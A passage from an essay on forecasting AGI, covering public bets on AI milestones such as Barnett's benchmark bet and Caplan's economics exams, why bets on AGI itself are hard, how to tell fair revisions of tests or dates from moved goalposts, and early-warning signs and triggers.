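One commenter objected that the offer did not contradict the post. Accepting the 2030 terms made sense only for someone who saw more than a 75 percent chance that at least two of the events would happen, whereas the post had claimed only a 30 percent chance of dangerous AI. Barnett replied that the events fell well short of AGI, so a person who gave AGI a 30 percent chance should give them a much higher one. He also said he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25 percent chance of winning to justify making it.

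Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult. After Google's Minerva model did so well on it that summer, he downloaded the problems and found many of them simple. The earlier record of 6.9 percent had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. He lowered his estimate of his chances of winning to 50 percent for the 2026 bet and 25 percent for the 2030 bet, the break-even point for each.

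Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Besiroglu conceded that December, and both paid. By March, nobody had shown that any of the seven events had happened. GPT-4's high score on MMLU was an average, but the terms required more than 80 percent on every subject. Barnett thought any win would probably be on a technicality, and he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early. One of the winners accepted the money but kept the option of returning it if later events favored the other side.

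Barnett had already moved his AGI date closer. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he gave a median of 2047 for AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent in a year, or has a comparable effect. He later said that his previous date, for AI that radically transforms human life, had been about 2070. His reasons for the change included his own use of ChatGPT, a forecasting model he had built, and a lower estimate of how long regulation would delay AI. He did not list the bet as a reason, and he said the MATH result had moved his AGI median by only a few years, because he had mostly learned that the benchmark was easy.

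A commenter argued that if the bet tested whether dangerous AI was likely by 2029, Barnett should accept that it was, since he had conceded within a year. Barnett disagreed because he saw a large gap between impressive software and a transformed world. His position is consistent, since he had chosen events that he expected to happen well before AGI. AGI would have looked distant if fewer than two of them had happened by 2026, but it could still be near or far if several did. Barnett therefore learned less about AGI by losing the bet than his opponents would have learned if he had won.

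### Caplan's economics exams

Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 labour economics exam, and it got a D. He thought at least 95 percent of new technologies fall far short of their promise, and saw little reason to treat AI differently. *AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) sets out the terms of his bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI that Barnett chooses, and mark them as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A on at least five; otherwise Caplan wins $500. Barnett paid his stake up front. He can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, if he thinks an exam is flawed or the marking is unfair.

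Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A and equivalent to fourth place in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He first suspected that the model had been trained on his blog post about the exam, although friends assured him that it could not have been. He then gave it an exam from a new course, which had no earlier exams to learn from. Caplan calls the result "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, where he reports that GPT-4 got the highest mark in the class.

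Caplan still did not concede, because he gave himself a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck. That is a reasonable estimate for a model that usually gets an A. If it independently has a 90 percent chance of an A on each exam, it will get fewer than five As on six exams about 11 percent of the time. At 80 percent per exam, that rises to 34 percent. Barnett also gave GPT-4 an A when he marked its answers to the first exam himself, but he wrote in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he was not yet sure current AI could win the bet.

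The marking is the least precise part of the terms, since Caplan judges his own bet. Some readers complained that he had taken off marks because GPT-4 did not share his politics. On a question about a universal basic income, he marked GPT-4 down partly for failing to describe the policy as obviously misguided. Barnett has some protection because he can appeal.

The exams changed Caplan's view of what AI can do, years before the bet is due to be settled, but they did not persuade him that AI will transform the economy soon. When he later made a bet with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, he still expected AI to be like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Under the terms Caplan gives in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or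 at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years would require average growth of about 7 percent a year, more than twice the recent rate.

Caplan's views on exams and on the economy are compatible, since a high test score need not mean that AI can do a job. A reader of the original bet criticised his use of base rates. Someone who always bets against new technologies will, by Caplan's own figure, be right at least 95 percent of the time, but will miss every technology that changes the world. Caplan's long winning streak is therefore weak evidence that he would recognise such a technology in advance.

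### Bets that are still open

The ten-task test that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on is also a bet, and it runs to the end of 2027. In their announcement, they promise to make their donations whoever wins, so the loser gives up no extra money, only some reputation. In an old, undated copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters give Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. Because of its age, that forecast is weak evidence of how the bet stands after the gains of 2026.

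Marcus had earlier offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AI would do at least three of five tasks. The tasks included answering complicated questions about a new novel, working as a cook and writing at least 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Musk had not accepted when *Mantic Monday* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed the offer. Metaculus forecasters later gave a 96 percent chance that AI would do at least three of the tasks before 2030.

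The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes a rule that only the bet's own Turing test will count. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations therefore did not win the bet for Kurzweil. The rule prevents a premature claim of victory, but it also requires somebody to hold the official test.

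| Bet | How precise was the milestone? | Did it resolve cleanly? | Did the loser's AGI date move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | Mostly numerical, though several benchmarks were easier than they looked | They paid without dispute, but before anyone had shown that the terms were met | Barnett's moved from about 2070 to 2047, for other reasons |
| Caplan and Barnett, 2023 | Clear pass mark, but Caplan does the marking | Open until January 2029 | No loser yet. Caplan changed his mind about AI's abilities but still expects slow economic change |
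| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Open until the end of 2027 | No loser yet |
| Kurzweil and Kapor | One specified test | Open until 2029 | No loser yet |
| Caplan and Karnofsky | Large change in world output, as judged by Caplan | Open until the end of 2044 | No loser yet |
| MacAskill's side and Moll's side, 2026 | Official statistic with rules for close calls | Open until early 2034 | No loser yet |

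The first two bets show that payment itself may do little to change a belief. Barnett paid in 2023 because he had already changed his mind, and Caplan changed his without paying. Both learned most by looking closely at the test, Barnett by reading the MATH problems and Caplan by marking GPT-4's answers. Having money and a reputation at stake may have encouraged them to look, but two cases are too few to tell whether they would have done so anyway.

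Refusing a bet is also hard to interpret. Barnett was later surprised that so few people had taken such favourable terms, and one commenter wondered whether people who predicted short timelines really believed in them. But Barnett and Besiroglu had offered only $1,000 in total, and at least two more people said they would have taken a share. Others may not have noticed how easy some of the benchmarks were.

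### Why few people bet on AGI itself

A bet on AGI needs either a definition both sides accept or someone to decide who won. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a safety researcher offers to bet $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years, with the outcome determined by how a Metaculus question resolves. At those odds, the researcher has to be more than 91 percent sure of winning to expect a profit. The researcher could be right about AGI and still lose if the question has not resolved by the deadline.

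Winning may also be worth little. If AGI makes everyone rich, an extra $1,000 will hardly matter, and if it kills everyone, the winner can't collect. If a bettor on MacAskill's side expects money to be worth half as much to them after an economic boom, they should take the bet only if they think the chance of a boom is above 33 percent, rather than 20 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 30 percent could sensibly refuse.

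The doubter can solve part of this problem by paying first. A commenter on Barnett and Besiroglu's offer describes such a bet between Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity. Caplan pays in advance, so Yudkowsky can spend the money before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky pays Caplan if none has happened by 1 January 2030.

A bet on the end of the world works much like a loan. If a doubter pays $100 now and gets back $200 in five years unless the world has ended, the believer is borrowing at about 15 percent a year. A bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended, so a believer who can borrow from a bank at 10 percent should do that instead, however likely they think the catastrophe is. The bet appeals only to believers who can't borrow that cheaply or who also want to make a public point.

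The doubter has to trust that the believer will still have the money later. Asking for collateral defeats much of the purpose, because the believer must then set aside money they wanted to use now. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, a bet that runs to the end of 2027, one commenter argued that donating money at once would be better than locking up twice as much to donate the same amount.

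Long waits cause trouble even when nobody expects a catastrophe. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived, and everyone agrees that the chance is 40 percent. The contract will pay 40 cents on average. If savings earn 5 percent interest, the present value of that is:

$0.40 / 1.05^10 = $0.25

A buyer should pay at most about 25 cents, so anyone who mistook that price for a probability would think AGI is much less likely than the buyer does.

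People betting against AGI have the same problem. A contract that pays $1 if AGI has *not* arrived is worth $0.60 / 1.05^10, or about 37 cents. The two contracts are together worth only 61 cents, although one of them is certain to pay $1. If the two sides must together put up the full dollar and earn no interest on it, people who agree on the probability will not trade. The believer's probability has to be at least 63 percentage points higher than the doubter's for both to expect a better return than they would get from saving. For a contract that lasts two years, the gap needs to be only about 10 points.

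A critic complained that Helm-Burger's side of the bet would return only 33 percent over almost eight years, even if it was certain to win. That is less than 4 percent a year, and the critic expected more from an index fund. Barnett and Besiroglu tried to reduce this problem by offering to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts. The complaint is strongest if the bettor has to set the stake aside. MacAskill, Moll and the others avoid most of the problem by putting up no money in advance and adjusting the final payment for inflation, but they have to trust one another to pay.

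### Betting on nearer events

People can avoid many of these problems by betting on something that should happen before AGI. Helm-Burger was not worried about collecting his winnings because he was betting only on "frightening progress" by 2030, rather than on AI having transformed the world by then. Barnett chose benchmarks partly because people who disagree about how suddenly AI will change the world can still agree that scores should rise before AGI arrives. Benchmark bets can also settle within a few years, when both sides still remember why they made them.

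The bettors then have to agree on how the event relates to AGI, and often they do not. According to the original LessWrong post, AI could improve itself dangerously through software engineering while self-driving cars still did not work. A commenter thought AGI might take over every country without being able to wash dishes. People with these views would find little comfort if robots failed the tasks on Barnett's list. Barnett could accept that AI had mastered the benchmarks and still expect it to take decades to transform the economy.

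A bet on economic growth is closer to what Barnett meant by transformative AI, and it does not depend on whether a benchmark is easy. But regulation or slow adoption could hold growth back after AGI arrives, so Moll and Ho could win even if MacAskill is right about when AGI will arrive. They may also have to wait until 2034 to collect, so their bet has some of the problems of long-term bets that a benchmark bet avoids.

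## How to tell a fair change of test from a moved goalpost

People who make a bet have to keep to its terms, but in the wider argument over AGI, anyone can drop a test after a machine passes it or name a later date after the old one goes by. Each side accuses the other of doing this to avoid admitting a mistake.

Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of AI, that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics said this wasn't thinking. People now call this the AI effect. If critics always respond this way, no achievement can count as evidence of machine intelligence.

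Critics complain that people who expect AGI soon postpone their dates and loosen their definition of it. Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single person around the end of 2025, then said in January 2026 that it might happen by the end of that year. Huang loosened the definition when he counted an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app as AGI.

It can be reasonable to change either a test for AGI or a predicted arrival date. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written around 2023, argues that people see the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Developers had to teach self-driving cars to stay in lane before they could discover that pranksters would put traffic cones on the hoods, or that a car might drive into wet concrete. Similarly, people assumed that chess required general intelligence because the only chess players they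 knew had it, until programs played well by searching through moves. A forecaster who never changed a predicted date would also be ignoring evidence.

The trouble is that these defences are available to everyone, including people who are simply refusing to learn.

### How far experts moved when they were wrong

Philip Tetlock measured this refusal in the research behind *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. They gave probabilities for political and economic events. For some forecasts, Tetlock also asked how likely their own view of the situation was to be right, and how likely each outcome was under that view and under its main rival. Bayes' rule uses these answers to calculate how much each expert's confidence in their view should change after the result. Tetlock later asked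 the experts how confident they were.

Tetlock divided the experts by thinking style. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many smaller ones and doubt grand theories. According to LeCompte's review, *Expert Political Judgment*, when their forecasts were wrong, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by an average of 19 percent of the amount Bayes' rule required, and foxes by 59 percent. When their forecasts were right, the averages were 80 percent for hedgehogs and 60 percent for foxes.

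Suppose an expert is 70 percent sure of a theory. An event has an 80 percent chance of happening if the theory is right and a 30 percent chance if its rival is right. The table applies Tetlock's averages to this invented case.

| Confidence in the theory, from 70% | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 86% | 40% |
| Average fox | 80% | 52% |
| Average hedgehog | 83% | 64% |

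The expert gives the event a 65 percent chance overall. Before seeing any result, someone who updates like the average hedgehog should therefore expect to gain about 6 points of confidence, which violates conservation of expected evidence, while someone who updates like the average fox should expect to gain almost none. Foxes reacted too weakly to both good and bad news, whereas hedgehogs reacted too weakly mainly to bad news.

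The study covered politics and economics, and some of the answers may have been careless. Collins points out that the experts were filling in a survey with little at stake. An expert who barely changed their estimate might have been rejecting a hasty earlier number rather than the evidence. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was also about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out.

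### "Almost right" and "only the timing was off"

LeCompte lists seven defences that Tetlock's experts used after a failed forecast. One was that the event almost happened, and another was that it would still happen eventually. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, also describes these two. A third defence on LeCompte's list is that the test was flawed. People on both sides of the AGI argument have used, or could use, all three.

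| Defence | From those who expected more of AI | From those who expected less |
|---|---|---|
| It was almost right | In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true at Anthropic and some other companies. | Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997 after resigning a game that analysts soon judged to be a draw. A draw in that game would have tied the match. |
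| Only the timing was off | Musk moved his date from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. | Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was "hitting a wall". In October 2025 he cited newer models as signs that scaling was fading. |
| The test was flawed | OpenAI blamed faulty tests for much of the plateau on SWE-bench Verified. | Bryan Caplan suspected that GPT-4 had already seen his exam. |

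Such defences are sometimes correct. OpenAI's audit did find faulty tests, but when Caplan gave GPT-4 a new exam, he found that his suspicion was wrong. Near misses can matter too, because a single event that almost happened can change who looks like the better forecaster. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. That advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

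The experts' defence is suspect because they used it selectively. Collins reports that they often claimed near misses for themselves, but almost none of them allowed rivals the same defence. Anyone who accepts that Amodei was nearly right about code should be as generous to a sceptic who misses by a similar margin.

A defence based on timing needs a new deadline, because without one nothing can refute it. Marcus could also reply that his "wall" concerned reliability rather than test scores, but he would then need to say what level of reliability would prove him wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* notes that people use "might happen" for probabilities as low as 10 percent and as high as 90, so almost no result can prove a forecast in those words wrong.

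### Four checks

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists are often right to protect a theory from a failed prediction. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he described theories as having a hard core that their supporters will not give up, surrounded by assumptions they are willing to change. Changing those assumptions is progress if the new version makes unexpected predictions and some of them come true. If the changes only explain away failures, the research programme is degenerating.

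Astronomy provides an example of each. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unseen planet was pulling it and calculated where that planet should be. Astronomers found Neptune there. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's odd motion, but nobody ever found it.

Lakatos's idea suggests four questions to ask when someone changes a test or a date:

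- Did they state the test's limitation before a machine passed it?
- Does the new test measure the same ability that they said the old one measured?
- Does the revised view predict something new?
- Would they have counted the opposite result against their view?

| Case | Limitation stated first | Same ability | New prediction | Opposite result would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rarely | No agreed successor | Yes, with a poor date | Often unclear |
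| ARC-AGI | Partly | Mostly, so far | Yes, but an easy one | Yes |
| Marcus's lists of failures | Yes | Broadly | Sometimes | Only with a pass mark |
| Kokotajlo's dates | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

People on both sides had proposed chess as a test of intelligence. Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. When Deep Blue took a game from Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said he now realised that chess did not require thought. He changed the test after the result, but he had made a clear prediction and openly gave it up. The mathematician Claude Shannon had predicted in 1950 that a good chess program would force people either to accept that machines can think or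 to narrow what they mean by thinking.

The new view of chess did lead to a prediction. If Deep Blue had won by fast search, the same method should fail at Go, which has far too many possible moves. It did, and Go programs became strong only after developers added machine learning. But in 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go, and it took 19 years.

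François Chollet does better on the first question. He introduced ARC in 2019 with a list of its weaknesses, including that nobody had established its validity and that its puzzles might be too few and too similar. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version in December 2024, he called the result a breakthrough but not AGI, and predicted that o3 would score below 30 percent on the second version. It scored about 3 percent. The prediction was easy because new versions are designed to start with low scores. He also set a condition for changing his mind, writing that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

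By that rule, each new version has to stay easy for people, but human results on the second and third versions leave some doubt about whether they are. If ordinary people cannot produce the new ideas that the fourth version is supposed to require, a low AI score will no longer measure what Chollet set out to test.

Marcus has published lists of simple questions that language models get wrong. *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (January 2020) includes one about how many frogs are on a log after some leave and others join. Later models answered many of the questions correctly, and in August 2020 he and Ernest Davis published new examples of GPT-3 failing. The blogger Scott Alexander predicted in 2022 that larger models would keep fixing whatever failures Marcus found. Marcus replied that developers might have trained on his examples, and that correcting them left the underlying weakness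 in place. He had described that weakness, the lack of a reliable model of the world, before the models improved, so he did not invent it to explain away their success.

Marcus's lists of errors are still weak evidence about progress, because a determined critic can nearly always find an error. If a model fails one simple question in 1,000, someone who tries 3,000 different questions has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If the next model is ten times as reliable, 30,000 questions give the same chance, and there are plenty of people online to try them. An error rate on questions chosen beforehand would be more informative. Marcus did commit himself in December 2022, when he correctly predicted that GPT-4 would still make up facts and reason unreliably. His ten-task test with Miles Brundage goes further, because it sets a pass mark that would count against him if AI reached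 it.

Daniel Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. Sarma and colleagues record that in late 2025 he moved from about 2027 to about 2030, and by November 2026 he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Those dates do not all refer to the same milestone, but he had published measurable predictions, and he moved his forecasts later when progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted and earlier when it sped up. His weakest change was to his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs, because no test could check it.

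Frequent reversals can also be a sign of overreaction. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin prove that if a person follows Bayes' rule, the squared changes in their probability *p* for an event should on average add up to the fall in *p* × (1 − *p*). Suppose a forecaster goes from 50 percent to 20 and back to 50. The squared changes add up to 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18, but *p* × (1 − *p*) starts and ends at 0.25, so it has not fallen. This can happen once by bad luck, but a forecaster who does it repeatedly is probably overreacting to news. Applying the check to Kokotajlo would require a long series of his probabilities for a single event by a single date.

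Lakatos set no time limit for a struggling theory to recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that without one, under Lakatos's standards no one ever has to abandon a theory. This is a serious gap for AGI, because "only the timing was off" can stay plausible for decades.

### When people do not share standards of evidence

The four checks only work if both sides can agree on what ability a test measures. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described young fields that lack this kind of agreement. Rival schools disagree about which questions matter and what counts as evidence, until one achievement gives them a common way of working, which he called a paradigm. Sarma and colleagues think the dispute over AGI resembles such a field. If so, more data may not settle it, and both sides may need a new idea that changes the question.

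They also suggest that the field may be in a "Kuhnian crisis", but a crisis occurs when a field's established paradigm begins to fail. The first description fits better, since AI engineers share methods and measures but have no accepted theory that connects a score to general intelligence. Even so, *AI 2027* and its critics Narayanan and Kapoor largely agreed on what to expect before 2029. Kuhn's description applies more to the argument in *Nature*, where some critics would not accept any amount of good behaviour as proof.

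Kuhn later argued that scientists can share values such as accuracy, simplicity and breadth but weigh them differently, and so choose different theories. Someone who cares most about accurate short-term predictions has good reason to trust METR's trend, while someone who wants an explanation of how intelligence works may find LeCun more convincing, although he offers no trend line.

### Money, reputation and friends

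People also hold views on AGI for reasons unrelated to evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that the earliest dates often come from the companies that invest the most, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other, though neither is evidence for the other. A company may also spend heavily only because it fears a competitor will build AGI first. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that weaker definitions of AGI have often spread as commercial incentives have grown. Sceptics have similar but smaller interests, since several sell books and newsletters to readers who expect doubt.

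Sounding confident helps commentators on both sides build a reputation. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's more overconfident forecasters tended to be more prominent in the media, which preferred decisive forecasters to cautious ones. A well-known commentator who admits an error may lose their audience.

Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can make their errors similar. This is another reason to doubt that the methods showing a shift towards earlier dates are independent. Forecasts can also influence events. Gordon Moore said that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chip makers believed they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. If investors fund AI because they expect AGI soon, their belief may help bring it closer.

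None of this shows that anyone is wrong. An executive with shares to sell would probably announce that AGI is near whether or not it is, so the announcement is almost no evidence either way. A statement that is unwelcome or against the speaker's interests is better evidence of sincerity. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. That suggests he believes what he says, but it does not make his predicted dates for AGI more accurate.

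### What might make evasion harder

Tetlock and colleagues want rival schools to negotiate bets that stake their reputations. Each side would write down in advance how likely a result is under its own view and under the other's, and a "Lakatosian scorecard" would give people a reason to honour the bet afterwards. For AGI, each side would publish both likelihoods before the next benchmark results. However, experts in Tetlock's earlier study had given such numbers in advance, and the hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, still changed their beliefs by only 19 percent of the amount their numbers required. The written record helps other people see the evasion more than it helps the forecaster see it.

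Held-out tests, which keep their questions secret, address the common excuse that a model had already seen the answers, though even a perfectly secret test can still measure the wrong ability. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests run by people outside the AI companies, with questions that change every month or that a program generates during the test. FrontierMath shows why independence matters, since the mathematicians who wrote its problems learned of OpenAI's funding and access only on the day the company announced o3's score.

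Conditional forecasts deal with another excuse, that something unexpected intervened. A forecaster might give one probability of AGI by 2030 if governments slow development and another if they do not. Sarma and colleagues recommend such questions because decision-makers need to know how their choices would change the outcome. But Tetlock found that asking about many detailed scenarios can inflate experts' probabilities. When experts considered ways Canada might break up or stay together, their probabilities added up to 158 percent on average, and those of the "foxes", his term for experts who draw on many ideas rather than one, added up to 209 percent. Forecasters should therefore also give an unconditional probability of AGI by 2030 and check that it is consistent with their conditional ones.

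### Early-warning lists and triggers

A list of warning signs is meant to specify in advance which events should worry people. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, proposed one in *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* (2020). He called the signs canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. Three of the signs have partly appeared.

| Etzioni's sign | Position in late 2026 |
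|---|---|
| AI that formulates its own learning problems | Partly met, if Anthropic's own rating of how much of its AI research Claude leads is right. |
| Self-driving cars | Partly met. Waymo sells rides without a driver in several American cities, but only within set areas. |
| AI doctors | Met on some written cases, but not across a doctor's whole job. |

Microsoft reported in 2025 that its system had correctly diagnosed about 85 percent of a set of difficult published cases, compared with 20 percent for a group of doctors. The doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, which favoured the system.

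Few people seem to have treated any of these as a warning. Driverless taxis led to arguments about road safety and drivers' jobs, not about superintelligence. One reason is that the signs arrived gradually, first in one suburb and then in a city, so the canary did not fall on any particular day. Etzioni had also not specified who should do what when it fell.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone offer a more systematic way to choose signs in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They ask experts which abilities depend on which others, and map the answers. An ability that many others depend on is a good canary, because progress on it could lead to progress on the rest. One of their examples is flexible memory, where GPT-5 still did badly in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues. This method gives a reason for each sign, which Etzioni's list mostly lacks. However, the map can be wrong if the experts'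 theories are wrong. Experts in 1958 would probably have said, wrongly, that playing chess well depends on general intelligence.

A trigger pairs a sign of progress with a planned response. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption that AGI is distant once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. People could still argue over whether either trigger had been met, because the first doesn't include a required success rate and the best figures for the second come from AI companies rating themselves. A usable version would specify what is measured, who judges it and what decision follows.

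### Whether any event could produce agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect a warning that everyone accepts. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke drift into a room where people were filling in forms. When people were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when two actors in the room ignored it. In Yudkowsky's view, a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. He thought no event before AGI would do the same, because experts could always explain why the latest result fell short of AGI.

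He also described asking a panel of researchers in 2017 to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one predicted that no system would reach 80 to 90 percent on the Winograd test of pronouns. The prediction held for two years, but by the end of 2019 a model had scored about 90 percent. Another panellist made a safer choice, predicting that a robot would not be able to unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The question is useful because it makes people state a limitation before a machine overcomes it.

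Katja Grace argued in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that Yudkowsky was wrong about fires and therefore about AI. She replied that people often ignore real alarms, and that they leave when several kinds of evidence build up, such as smoke, noise and other people leaving. People also act on many risks without waiting for one event that makes concern respectable. She argues that a public survey or a few respected people speaking openly can do some of what an alarm does.

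Events since then give each of them some support. After GPT-6 Astra, people argued about the word "AGI" and reached no consensus, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But governments and the public responded to GPT-4 strongly enough to reassure some of the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, and METR's November report led several forecasters to change their dates. People can respond to a warning without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, so a government that has set its triggers in advance need not wait for consensus.
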